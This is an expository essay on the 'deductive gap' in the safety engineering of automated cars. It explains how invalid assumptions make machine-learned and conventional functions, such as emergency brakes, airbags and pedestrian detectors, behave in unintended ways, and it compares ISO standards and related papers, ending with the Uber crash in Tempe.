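# The deductive gap in machine learning: invalid assumptions, wrongly learned features and unintended behaviour

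## How a safety-critical function is specified, built and checked

A safety-critical system, such as an airbag or the software of a self-driving car, can injure or kill people if it misbehaves. To build one, engineers start with a broad purpose and rewrite it in steps, each more concrete than the last, until they have something a machine can run. Every step relies on assumptions about the world. If one of them is false, the finished system can meet its written requirements and still do something nobody wanted. Automotive safety engineers call this mismatch the deductive gap.

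Gauerhof, Munk and Burton (2018), three engineers at Bosch, argued that this gap takes a different form in machine learning, where an algorithm fits a function's parameters to data. The question here is whether, and in what sense, they were right. The answer determines how far engineers can check a learned component with the methods they already use for ordinary software, and what they have to add.

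### Levels of abstraction

A level of abstraction is one layer of description of a system. The V-model is the usual picture of how the layers fit together. The left arm of the V descends from goals through requirements and architecture to code, and the right arm climbs back up through tests, each of which checks the layer opposite it. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) describes the left arm as a stack of system models. In this paper, a system model is a set of mappings *f*: *I* → *O* from the inputs the system can receive to the outputs it gives, and it can be as loose as a paragraph of text or as strict as a formal specification.

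In their example, the top-level safety goal is that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. Nobody can test this until "unintentionally" is defined, so the engineers rewrite the goal to say that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. They then have to give "obstacle" a technical meaning, for example an object of a certain kind on a certain trajectory, and further down decide which patterns in a radar or video signal count as an object. Below that are the division between hardware and software, the modules and the code. Each layer is the specification for the one beneath it.

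The safety goal is already a translation of what people want, which is for road users to come to no harm. It forbids all unintended braking, including braking that harms nobody, on the assumption that this is a reasonable way to protect people. The aimed purpose is what people want from the system, including what nobody wrote down. The intended functionality is narrower. ISO (2022), the international standards body, defines it as the specified functionality of the vehicle, and adds that the behaviour a developer specifies might not match what the driver expects.

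### Verification and validation

Verification compares one explicit description with another, or an implementation with its description. For example, engineers check whether a module meets its specification and whether the modules together implement the architecture. They do this at every layer of the V, using reviews, simulation, tests and sometimes formal proof. Validation checks whether the system serves its intended purpose in the real world. Safety validation appears once in the diagram, at the top of the right arm, opposite the safety goals.

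A system can pass the first kind of check and fail the second. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a case from a court decision about an airbag. An airbag should open in an accident and stay shut otherwise, but a car has no sensor for accidents. The designers therefore had the airbag open when acceleration in a certain direction exceeded a set value. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the airbag opened, which led to a crash. The code would have passed a test against the acceleration threshold, because the fault was in the specification, which used acceleration as a substitute for an accident.

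ISO describes validation as assurance, based on examination and tests, that a system will meet its acceptance criteria with sufficient confidence. A criterion might be a maximum accident rate per kilometre, derived from traffic statistics, and the matching test might be an endurance run of a fixed number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton accept test driving only as a supplement. A car that has driven a route safely may not have encountered every environmental condition that matters, so the distance it covered does not show that it is free of failures.

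### Danger without a broken part

Two standards each cover part of the safety of a car's electronics. The older, ISO 26262, was first published in 2011. Its current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour. It distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a failed memory cell, from systematic failures, such as a programming mistake present in every copy of the product. Developers first identify the hazardous events the system could cause. They then write a safety goal for each event and assign it an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), which determines how strict the later requirements are.

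All this assumes that the function would be safe if it worked as specified. That is a strong assumption for a system that has to perceive its surroundings, because cold and fog can blur the camera image and ice up the radar even when no component is faulty. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, which arise from functional insufficiencies. ISO divides these into two kinds. An *insufficiency of specification* is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an unusual road sign that the car cannot process because nobody included it. A *performance insufficiency* is a limit of technical capability, such as the range of a sensor.

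Neither does harm unless a specific circumstance, called the triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The poor recognition was already present as a performance insufficiency, and whatever made that particular sign look like a vehicle was the triggering condition. The component's error then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole car, and whether anyone gets hurt depends on the traffic behind and on whether someone can regain control in time.

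The line between ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 is partly a convention. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be read as systematic faults, but separates the two because they call for different measures. Spanfelner and colleagues had wanted the second edition of ISO 26262 to cover insufficiencies. They argued that almost every function contains some insufficiency, so a standard that consistently excluded them would have to exclude even the airbag and would be nearly useless. ISO instead issued a preliminary specification in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, in 2022. It does not intend the new standard for existing systems with well-trusted methods of design and testing, among which it names airbags. But it does assign the functional insufficiencies of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, including machine learning, to ISO 21448.

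As of October 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* and the 2022 edition of its *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* are still current, though ISO is revising both. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 of the functional safety standard is scheduled to start on 14 October 2026. The draft's scope expressly excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, so the division of labour between the two standards looks set to stay. The revision of the intended functionality standard is at an earlier stage, with a working draft under study since July 2026.

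### How a network comes to detect pedestrians

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton chose a convolutional neural network, then the dominant type of learned function for image recognition, for their detector. People collect images and label them, typically by drawing a box around each pedestrian and noting the class. The network learns to detect pedestrians from these labelled images, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

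The network consists of successive layers of small computational units, called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. In a convolutional layer, the same small grid of weights, for example three by three pixels, slides across the image, so a given pattern produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers take the responses of earlier ones as input. The network finally outputs a score for each class and the coordinates of a box.

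At first the weights are random and the output is worthless. Training improves it through a loss, a single number for how far the output departs from the label. A common choice for the class is −log *p*, where *p* is the score that the network gave to the correct answer: about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9, about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. A second term penalises a misplaced box. An algorithm called backpropagation then computes how the loss *L* would change with a slight change in each weight *w*, and the training program shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

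*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small step size. The program repeats this over the whole collection of images many times, until the loss no longer falls by a useful amount.

A low loss on the training images is weak evidence that a network will work on new ones, since a large network can fit peculiarities of the training images that do not recur elsewhere (overfitting). Developers therefore measure the error rate on labelled images held back from training, called the test set. They often keep a third portion, the validation set, for choosing settings during development. Despite the name, good results on this set are not validation in the safety engineer's sense, because its images usually come from the same collection as the rest.

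The class score is called confidence. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton caution that it does not express the probability that the object exists, even though it looks like a probability. A system reports a pedestrian when the score exceeds a threshold. With a lower threshold, it misses fewer pedestrians but reports more that aren't there. Better engineering can improve this trade-off, but Spanfelner and colleagues hold that it never disappears in object recognition.

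In the lower half of the V, training also replaces the complete software specification with sample data, which specify the right answer only for those samples. Code coverage rules may require developers to test every untrained neuron, and Spanfelner and colleagues agree that someone must show that the neurons behave as neurons should. But this supports no conclusion about the safety goals until someone also shows that the neurons together can learn the relevant relations in the world.

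### The running example: a pedestrian detector

In an automated car, perception uses sensor data to build a model of the surroundings. Planning uses this model to choose the car's behaviour and trajectory, and trajectory control then operates the brakes and steering. The pedestrian detector described by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton is part of perception. It takes video frames from a camera and performs classification (is this a pedestrian, and of which class?) and localisation (where in the frame?). Planning needs both results. If the confidence is too low for a clear decision, the car should drive defensively, for instance by keeping a larger safety distance.

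The detector can contribute to harm in two ways. If it misses a pedestrian, the car brakes too late or not at all, against the safety goal of not harming pedestrians. If it invents one, the car may brake or swerve for no reason. The requirements are meant to keep both errors within bounds:

- The network classifies pedestrians from a minimum size of *X*₁ pixels in height and *X*₂ in width.
- It detects a person even when *Y* per cent of the body is hidden.
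- It reports fewer than *W*₁ pedestrians who are not there (false positives) per 1,000 frames.
- It misses fewer than *W*₂ pedestrians (false negatives) per 1,000 frames.
- It makes fewer than *B*₁ misclassified detections.
- Its confidence reflects how uncertain the classification really is.
- The reported position is off by less than *C*₁ pixels vertically and *C*₂ horizontally.

The letters are placeholders for values that depend on the car, the camera and the driving task. An example with invented but plausible figures shows how a driving task determines a number of pixels. A car travels at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. With half a second of delay and a deceleration of 7 m/s², it needs about 21 metres to stop. At that distance, a child one metre tall appears 1,000 × 1 / 21, or roughly 48, pixels tall to a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, so *X*₁ is 48. On a wet road that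 allows only 4 m/s², the stopping distance grows to 31 metres, at which the same child is 32 pixels tall. A detector that only just meets the 48-pixel requirement would then recognise the child too late, and testing it against that requirement would not reveal the problem.

The limits per 1,000 frames need similar care. At 30 frames per second, 1,000 frames last 33 seconds. Suppose *W*₂ is 1 and the engineers read it as an average over a long drive. The detector may then miss a pedestrian in 99 out of 100,000 frames, or about an hour of driving. If these misses are scattered, they may hardly matter, because the next frame corrects each one. But 99 consecutive misses of the same person last more than three seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 45 metres in that time.

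Gauerhof, Munk and Burton ask that the data for checking these requirements represent real situations, but not in the proportions in which they occur, because critical situations may be rare and still need adequate coverage in both training and testing. The data must also contain enough variants of pedestrians, and checking that the detector does not discriminate by attributes such as age, gender and race requires labels for those attributes.

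Safety engineers bring such evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton draw theirs in the Goal Structuring Notation, a kind of diagram in which claims branch into narrower claims until each rests on evidence, with the context and assumptions noted alongside. Their top claim is that the learned function meets its intended functionality. They argue for it by reducing three root causes of functional insufficiency: use cases that the specification leaves out (underspecification), meaning lost between what people want and what they write down (the semantic gap), and the deductive gap. Under each cause they list "validation targets", which are claims such as "the environment is sufficiently well known". ISO later used the term for numerical values. They did not train or test a detector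 against these targets, and they note that the argument still lacks a justification for why the three root causes should be enough.

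## What the deductive gap is

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton define the deductive gap as "using invalid assumptions on different abstraction levels causing an unintended functionality". Taken literally, this describes the cause of the gap. The gap itself is the difference between what people meant a description or system to achieve and what it achieves.

An example with invented figures shows how this can happen without any machine learning. Engineers are specifying an automatic emergency brake for speeds up to 50 km/h. They assume that the car can decelerate at 8 m/s² and that 0.3 seconds pass before the brakes take hold. At speed *v*, with delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

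*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, this comes to 4.17 + 12.06, or 16.2 metres. The engineers add a small margin and require the brake to trigger when a pedestrian is 17 metres ahead. Programmers implement the requirement correctly. In tests on a dry track, the brake triggers at 17 metres every time, and the car stops just under 80 centimetres short of the dummy.

On a wet road the tyres allow a deceleration of only 5 m/s², so the car needs 23.5 metres to stop and hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h. No part has failed, and the software meets its specification. The mistake lies in the step from "stop before hitting anyone" to "trigger at 17 metres", which works only if the road allows a deceleration of at least 7.5 m/s², a condition missing from the specification.

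### Where the term comes from

Spanfelner and colleagues described most of the idea in a 2012 paper, before it was called the "deductive gap". They called the knowledge that connects two neighbouring levels of description a *deductive model*. If *A* and *B* are two such descriptions, a deductive model is a mapping *F*: *A* → *B* that translates the inputs, outputs and functions of *A* into those of *B*. In the airbag case, *F* translated "accident" into "acceleration above a set value".

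A translation like this groups different situations together and treats them alike. Engineers verify the step by showing that *A* and *B* react the same way once *F* has translated between them. This check assumes that *F* is correct. It does not test whether the situations in a group share the properties that matter, so it will still succeed if *F* groups a crash with a pothole.

Spanfelner and colleagues use the term "specification gap" only for cases in which developers have nothing but sample data to connect the safety goals with the software requirements. Machine learning is one of their examples. The airbag, by contrast, had a complete but too simple model, which engineers could in principle have examined before they built anything.

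The term "deductive gap" was in print by 2018, when Gauerhof, Munk and Burton used it for their pedestrian detector. For the term, they cite a 2016 handbook chapter by Wilhelm, Ebel and Weitzel on the functional safety of driver assistance systems. Ebel and Wilhelm had also worked on the 2012 paper, as had Branz, who then co-wrote the most detailed account of the concept, *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (Poddey, Brade and colleagues, 2019). That paper turns the concept into a formal scheme. It builds on the 2012 paper and cites neither the chapter nor the pedestrian study. *Formalisation and algorithmic approach to the automated driving validation problem* (Stellet, Brade and colleagues, 2019), a compact version for a conference in June of that year, calls the deductive gap the root cause of the difficulty of validating automated driving.

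*Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (Di Placido, Ferry and Deantoni, 2026) credits this conference paper with introducing the notion. That cannot be right, because Gauerhof, Munk and Burton had used the term a year earlier and attributed it to a still older text. The 2019 papers added the formal scheme.

### Purpose, context and realization

Poddey and colleagues start from a triangle of *realization*, *purpose* and *context*. For example, engineers build an automated car (the realization) to drive on a motorway (the purpose), specifically on German motorways in daylight (the context). The same triangle recurs at every level of abstraction. A radar sensor inside the car is also a realization, with its own smaller purpose and context.

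The three corners depend on each other. Metal structures beside the road matter to a car that uses radar, while heat radiation may not matter until someone fits a sensor that responds to it. Engineers therefore can't decide which parts of the world are relevant without knowing what they are building. Nor can they tell whether a set of test drives is representative, because a representative sample has to reflect whatever the system is sensitive to.

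In the braking example, the figure of 8 m/s² describes tyres on a road surface. It therefore connects two corners, the realization (the tyres) and the context (the road surface), and it can become false when either changes.

Nobody can describe any of the corners completely. A car on public roads can meet an unlimited number of circumstances, and new ones appear after it goes on sale. Poddey and colleagues call such surroundings an *open context*. The purpose depends on expectations that people can state for a particular situation but cannot list for every situation. Even the realization is something its makers only partly know, because the behaviour of a complex system emerges from how its components interact.

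### What is valid, what engineers expect and what happens

Each combination of a purpose, a context and a realization is one possible solution. Poddey and colleagues use three sets of them.

The first set contains the valid solutions. A perfectly valid system would carry no risk, but no complex system in an open context achieves this. Developers therefore aim for a system without *unreasonable* risk to users and society (and, less importantly, to the manufacturer). In the scheme, T̃ denotes the perfectly valid solutions and T̃ + loss denotes the larger set, which allows some loss. The boundary of this larger set is blurred and moves over time because it depends on what a society is willing to accept.

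The expected system, T̄, is everything the developers have modelled, in their heads, in documents or in code. The effective system, T†, is how the product actually behaves on real roads and what purpose it then serves. On the wet road, the expected stopping distance was 16.2 metres and the effective distance was 23.5 metres.

Development succeeds if two conditions hold:

T̄ ≈ T† and T† ∈ (T̃ + loss)

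The developers must understand the system they have built well enough, and the system must be acceptable. Both conditions must also hold under some stress, such as unusual weather. The deductive gap threatens both, because a false assumption makes the effective system differ from the expected one and may put it outside the valid set.

Engineers cannot inspect T† or the valid set directly. Poddey and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary observer who knows everything and can sort all possible solutions into those that are perfectly valid and those that are not. If that observer wrote down the boundary, validation would reduce to verification, because engineers could compare their design with an explicit description. Without the observer, they have to collect arguments and evidence at each level of abstraction that the description is adequate, and judge these against quality criteria.

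The arguments have to cover assumptions because every deduction adds new ones. Deductions include writing the purpose as requirements, splitting a system into parts, simplifying a physical model and turning a specification into code. In each case, the new description matches the old one only if certain assumptions hold, and engineers usually have not stated them all. Poddey and colleagues ask developers to state every assumption and provide evidence for it. Even a temporary failure of an assumption, as on a wet day, opens a gap.

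A more detailed specification may not solve the problem. If the engineers added separate braking distances for rain, snow, gravel and worn tyres, the specification's writers would have to keep more interactions in mind. Poddey and colleagues regard this complexity as another source of error, which adds to the difference between T̄ and T†. They recommend a compromise, in which developers spell out part of the problem and design the system to tolerate deviations in the rest.

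### Why a lost case stays lost

Each team in a large project works only from the description handed down by the level above, which keeps the project manageable. The programmers of the emergency brake receive the figure of 17 metres without the reasoning behind it, and their instructions don't mention wet roads. However well they implement the figure, they can't recover a case that the level above left out.

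Poddey and colleagues conclude from this that if any deduction drops a relevant case, no further deduction from the result can restore it. The engineers have to return at least to the level where the case was lost, which here is the calculation that contained 8 m/s². Allowing something harmful in an earlier description is easier to correct, because a later design step can still exclude it.

Spanfelner and colleagues give a more realistic example, an emergency brake that relies on radar alone. Its designers represent vehicles by patterns of radar reflections. If the sensor does not measure height, a drinks can or a gully cover may look like a car, and the brake may trigger unnecessarily. Once the design represents a car and a can by the same signal, no later calculation on that signal can tell them apart. The engineers can change the function, for instance by making it react only to moving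 objects, but it would then no longer brake for a stationary car. Otherwise, they can try to show that the dangerous situation is rare enough to tolerate.

When engineers have to return to a higher level, they can typically reuse only part of the validation work for the levels they abandon. Poddey and colleagues therefore want a validation argument for every deduction when it is made. If the first requirements omit a case, the omission will have affected every level below by the time of the final safety validation.

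### When the tests share the mistake

Tests can miss such a loss because engineers usually base them on the same assumptions about the world as the design. A team that forgot wet roads when calculating the braking distance may also forget to test on them. When a test appears to support a false claim, Poddey and colleagues call this a *misleading argument*, which they consider much worse than missing evidence.

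A test can support a misleading argument even when it includes the decisive condition. Suppose the testers of the emergency brake do drive on a wet day, but at 35 km/h. The engineers' model predicts that the car will stop in 8.8 metres, but it needs 12.4. Since the brake triggers at 17 metres, the car still stops in front of the dummy, and the testers record a pass. Readers of the test report would take this as evidence that the brake works on wet roads, although the stopping distance in the same run shows that the 8 m/s² assumption was false.

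The scheme's remedy is an *assumption monitor*, a check during development or operation that a stated assumption still holds. In this example, a monitor could compare the deceleration the car achieves in hard braking with the 8 m/s² the engineers assumed. It would have flagged the run at 35 km/h, before anyone was harmed. The monitor has to be independent of the model it checks, because one that calculated the stopping distance from the assumed deceleration would repeat the error.

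The three sets overlap in various ways, and a ring around the expected system represents those deviations from it that monitors cover. This produces eleven numbered areas. Five of them matter most here, and the braking example can illustrate each:

| Area | Does the system behave as expected? | Is the result acceptable? | What can reveal a problem? | Emergency brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | There is none | Dry road at 50 km/h: the car stops in 16.2 m |
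| 2 | Yes | No | Tests and analysis based on the engineers' own model | The model includes 5 m/s² for wet roads, but the brake still triggers at 17 m |
| 4 | No | No | An assumption monitor | Wet road at 50 km/h: a monitor reports the low deceleration |
| 5 | No | No | Only serious harm | The same, without a monitor |
| 6 | No | Yes, by chance | Real-world observation; tests based on the model appear to confirm it | Wet road at 35 km/h without a monitor: the car stops in 12.4 m |

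Ordinary verification and validation are useful in area 2, because the engineers' model already contains the problem. A simulation with the wet-road value would show the collision, whereas in areas 4 and 5 such a simulation would show nothing wrong. Areas 4 and 5 differ in whether anyone thought to monitor the assumption. If nobody did, the engineers learn of the problem from an accident, which they can't explain with their model.

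A system in area 6 is safe for reasons other than those its developers believe, so they don't know what would make it unsafe. Raising the speed from 35 to 50 km/h moves the brake from area 6 to area 5. Poddey and colleagues worry especially about systems close to the limit of what society accepts. If that limit shifts, a system in area 6 can become unacceptable without anyone noticing, because the developers' model places it somewhere else.

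According to Poddey and colleagues, only real-world observation can uncover areas 5 and 6, and even this is unreliable because no fleet of test cars encounters all the relevant events. They therefore add a second barrier to the monitoring of assumptions. Developers define constraints that keep the system away from dangerous states whatever the cause, and prepare a response, such as a safe stop, for when the system comes close to violating one. A constraint may still prevent harm if an assumption fails unnoticed.

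An engineer cannot say which area a real product is in without knowing T† and the valid set, and nobody knows them. The areas can still help to decide where to spend effort, and Poddey and colleagues use them for this purpose to compare the safety standards. In their reading, ISO 26262 gives good support once engineers have an adequate description of the system, but that description has to come from somewhere else. The standard for the intended functionality, then still a preliminary specification for driver assistance, does address invalid assumptions. They warn its users against merely collecting the events that trigger hazardous behaviour, because such events are examples and the analysis should concentrate on the weakness behind them.

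### A wide sense and a narrow one

According to Poddey and colleagues, a deductive gap can arise at any step between the first product idea and the finished code. They consider even the semantic gap to be one type of deductive gap.

In practice, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton use the term more narrowly than the 2018 definition suggests. Its mention of different abstraction levels makes it sound equally broad, but they treat requirements underspecification and the semantic gap as separate causes to be dealt with first, and then assume that people understand and describe the intended functionality well. The deductive gap is what can still go wrong between that description and the implementation, including unsuitable training data, overfitting, wrongly learned features and differences between the training computer and the one in the car.

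The emergency brake is a clear case of a deductive gap in the wide sense, but it hardly qualifies in the narrow sense, because the specification left out wet roads and the implementation was faultless. Judging whether machine learning changes the deductive gap therefore requires using the same sense for learned and ordinary functions. Comparing only the step to implementation in a learned function with all the steps in an ordinary one would show differences that have nothing to do with learning.

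The word "deduction" adds to the confusion. In logic, a deduction is valid if true premises guarantee a true conclusion. An automotive engineer's deduction offers no such guarantee, which is why there can be a gap. Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) use the word as logicians do. They modelled several designs of the module that makes decisions for an automated car within its lane, and proved them safe with KeYmaera X, a tool for *deductive verification*. Such a proof applies only to the model, and the deductive gap in the automotive sense lies between the model and the road. If a model assumed a deceleration of 8 m/s² on every road, one could prove without error that the emergency brake always stops the car in time, but on a wet road the real car would still hit the pedestrian. Formal proof does have the advantage that its assumptions must be explicit.

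Poddey and colleagues mention "concretization" as another name for the same steps, and it would have been a better one. In a footnote they stretch "deduction" further to cover *inductive* model building, which means deriving a model from particular observations, as in training a network on labelled images. They call the resulting gap, and the validation it requires, comparable to the deductive gap.

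This seems to conflict with the claim by Gauerhof, Munk and Burton that the gap differs for learned functions. Both positions can hold if a false assumption makes the system depart from its purpose in both cases, but the assumption enters in a different way. The definition can't settle whether that difference matters in practice, because the answer depends on how networks learn.

### Design illusions

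Di Placido and colleagues worked through a case with a real drone, the very small open-source Crazyflie. It was meant to fly through an apartment by following the walls without touching them. The developers relied on three assumptions: the forward-facing sensor would detect a wall early enough, the drone's estimate of its own position would be accurate enough, and every obstacle detected on its path would trigger an avoidance manoeuvre.

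The drone repeatedly hit the wall, although the developers found no error in the implementation. Any of the three assumptions could have been responsible, so they examined the flight recordings. The controller had to keep a safety distance of 200 millimetres. At one point the localisation system reported 210 millimetres when the actual distance was 190. The controller had only the reported figure, which met the requirement, so it continued on its course. The collisions occurred when the difference between the estimated and actual distances became large, which showed that the second assumption was false.

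To fix this, Di Placido and colleagues suggest including the localisation error in the model and keeping a larger estimated distance when the error increases. With an error of 20 millimetres, the drone would have to keep an estimated distance of 220 millimetres. This works only if the developers can say how large the error may become, which is a new assumption that needs its own evidence.

They call cases like this *design illusions*, meaning continued reliance on invalidated assumptions and the false confidence that results. An implementation bug differs because the program departs from its formal specification. They distinguish four behaviours to locate illusions in a project. The *assumed behaviour* is what people have in mind before they formalise anything, and the *expected behaviour* is what their models specify. The *expected behaviour under illusions* is that specification when one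 of its assumptions does not hold. The *observed behaviour* is what the system does in simulation or operation.

Di Placido and colleagues add illusions as a fourth category of discrepancy to those in the three-set scheme. They probably don't need one, because Poddey and colleagues already describe models whose assumptions fail unnoticed in areas 5 and 6, and the false confidence is close to what they call a misleading argument. The newer paper focuses more on what happens after the failure. It proposes recording which assumptions failed, under what conditions and with what effect, so that designers can reuse the knowledge. So far this is a concept with one example, and methods for automatically extracting assumptions from models and code are future work.

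### Is it more than wrong requirements?

One could object that the deductive gap is just another name for wrong requirements. The emergency brake lacked a requirement for wet roads, the drone lacked one for localisation error, and the airbag lacked one for potholes. Engineers also did not need the concept to take assumptions seriously. *Deriving safety requirements according to ISO 26262 for complex systems* (Frese, Hatebur and Aryus, 2012) had already proposed ways to handle assumptions while deriving safety requirements.

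The objection has some force, because after any accident without a broken part, someone can write down a requirement that would have prevented it. But because this is always possible, it does little to explain any particular accident. The drone had a sensible requirement to stay 200 millimetres from the wall, but a belief about its localisation was wrong. The slides *Model Based Assurance Challenges for Self Driving Cars* allow for this distinction by listing a requirements gap, an assumption gap and an implementation gap separately.

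The concept also has practical consequences that "the requirements were wrong" does not. It gives engineers a reason to expect tests to pass despite the error if the test designers shared the false assumption. More tests of the same kind are then almost useless, and the engineers need evidence from a different source. The concept also shows that they need to go back to the step where the assumption was introduced. And it covers requirements that were right when someone wrote them. A brake designed for a dry country can become dangerous when the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainy one, even if the specification stays the same.

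These gains are modest. The concept does not show which assumption is false, and the dangerous ones are often unstated. Poddey and colleagues ask for a sufficiently complete list of assumptions, but accept that a formal proof of their validity is impossible in an open context. They also concede that existing tools are far from able to manage so much interrelated knowledge, and that no unified theory exists for combining the different kinds of evidence. They offer no trial showing that teams using their scheme find more errors than teams that simply review their requirements carefully.

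Almost any failure of an intact system can be attributed to some false assumption, so the diagnosis "deductive gap" gives almost no information on its own. It becomes informative when an engineer can name the assumption, the step that introduced it and the conditions under which it fails. For the emergency brake, the assumption is a deceleration of 8 m/s². It was introduced in the calculation of the trigger distance, and it fails on any road where the car brakes at less than 7.5 m/s².

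## How it differs from underspecification and the semantic gap

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton introduce each of their three root causes of functional insufficiency with a question. For underspecification, they ask what the intended functionality is and where its limits lie. For the semantic gap, they ask how to describe that functionality. For the deductive gap, they ask which requirements engineers can deduce for the function itself, here a neural network.

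They call the deductive gap specific to the implementation, although the last question sounds as if it is still about writing requirements. Their work on the other two causes, by contrast, produces a specification that depends on the task but not on the technology. It is therefore easier to think of the three causes as concerning what people intend, how they describe it and how engineers implement it.

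### Three ways to miss a firefighter

According to Gauerhof, Munk and Burton, underspecification might occur if the intended functionality is more diverse than the specification. This could never happen under ISO's definition, which equates the intended functionality with the specified one. Their definition of underspecification makes sense only if "intended" refers to the function's purpose, so that the specified use cases cover only part of what the function has to handle. A more general requirement does not necessarily help. "Detect every person" covers all the missing cases, but it doesn't specify which images to collect or whom to include in a test. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton warn that generalizing in this way can leave the safety requirements inadequately defined.

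In their example, the specification of the pedestrian detector does not explicitly include firefighters, so the data set may not contain any. The network would then get no training on people in helmets and protective suits, and might not recognize a firefighter on the road. The test images come from the same data set, so they may lack firefighters too.

The problem might go unnoticed even if the test set includes a few firefighters. Suppose the test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, two of them firefighters, and the detector misses both firefighters and 98 other people. Its miss rate is 1 per cent. If it had recognized both firefighters, the rate would have been 0.98 per cent. Nobody would notice the difference, although the detector missed every firefighter. A separate count for firefighters would reveal the problem, but only if somebody thought to make one.

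In the 2018 paper, the semantic gap means relying on implicit knowledge when claiming that a system satisfies its safety goals. For machine learning, Gauerhof, Munk and Burton apply it to claims that the reference data are relevant. To extend their example, suppose everyone on the project assumes that firefighters are pedestrians, but the labelling instructions describe a pedestrian as a person on foot in everyday clothes. The labellers therefore leave firefighters unmarked, and the network learns to treat them as background even though they appear in the data set.

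A deductive gap in their narrow sense could cause the same miss even if the specification, the instructions and the labels were correct. If most training images show firefighters beside a fire engine, the network may learn to rely on the engine and miss a firefighter who stands alone. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton ask developers to check the data for such unintended relations between objects.

The car fails to detect the firefighter in each of these cases, but the remedies differ. Collecting more pictures of fires would help if the data lacked firefighters. It would do little if the labellers kept leaving firefighters unmarked, and it might strengthen the network's reliance on the fire engine.

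### Where other authors draw the lines

Gauerhof, Munk and Burton admit that they have not justified treating the three causes as jointly sufficient. To do so, they would have to show that a function without faults cannot become hazardous in any other way. They also do not justify their assumption that people understand and describe the intended functionality well. This matters because, as the firefighter example shows, an omission from the specification can also make the data set unsuitable, a problem they treat under the deductive gap. They acknowledge this dependency, and some of their evidence, such as run-time monitoring, supports claims about both underspecification and the semantic gap.

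*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses "semantic gap" more broadly than Burton did a year earlier. It defines the gap as the difference between people's implicit, ambiguous intentions and the explicit specification, which is almost the 2018 definition of underspecification. The gap arises when the intentions are more diverse than the specification. The paper gives three root causes: the complexity of the surroundings, the complexity of the system and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. The transfer matters because a car without a backup driver needs a specification for every situation, including those in which it can't reach a completely safe state.

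With machine learning, a network can learn from examples what nobody can write down as rules. Burton and colleagues argue that this only moves the difficulty, because instead of deriving a specification, engineers have to demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent. In the 2018 paper's terms, the problem moves from the semantic gap to the deductive gap.

Poddey and colleagues count the semantic gap as a deductive gap, and use "semantic gap" only for what goes wrong when people put something into words. They use "specification gap" for the difference between the effect of a concrete specification and the valid solution people implicitly aimed at. This difference can accumulate over several steps. They consider the term "functional insufficiency" partly misleading, because readers might apply it only to the functional level and overlook mistakes at other levels.

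ISO 21448 has two categories where Gauerhof, Munk and Burton have three. The omitted firefighter and the poor labelling instructions are probably both insufficiencies of specification, while reliance on the fire engine is a performance insufficiency. But a performance insufficiency does not always involve a false assumption. For example, a camera's limited range is a performance insufficiency even if the engineers know the range exactly and can restrict the car's speed to suit it.

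| Why the detector misses the firefighter | Gauerhof, Munk and Burton | Burton and colleagues | Poddey and colleagues | ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of firefighters | Underspecification | Semantic gap | Deductive gap | Insufficiency of specification |
| The labelling instructions leave them out by mistake | Semantic gap | Semantic gap | Deductive gap, of the semantic type | Insufficiency of specification |
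| The network relies on the fire engine | Deductive gap | Outside the semantic gap | Deductive gap | Performance insufficiency |

"Underspecification" also has an unrelated meaning in machine learning, which is that many different learned functions fit the training data equally well. A detector can have this problem even if its requirements mention every kind of pedestrian. "Requirements underspecification" is a clearer name for what Gauerhof, Munk and Burton mean.

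### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an automated driving system that was still under development. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from data that the system had recorded:

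| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
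| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. The software gave no goal to objects classed as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking across the road as a succession of new objects, each either standing still or travelling along a lane.

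The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their measured movement that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman as one.

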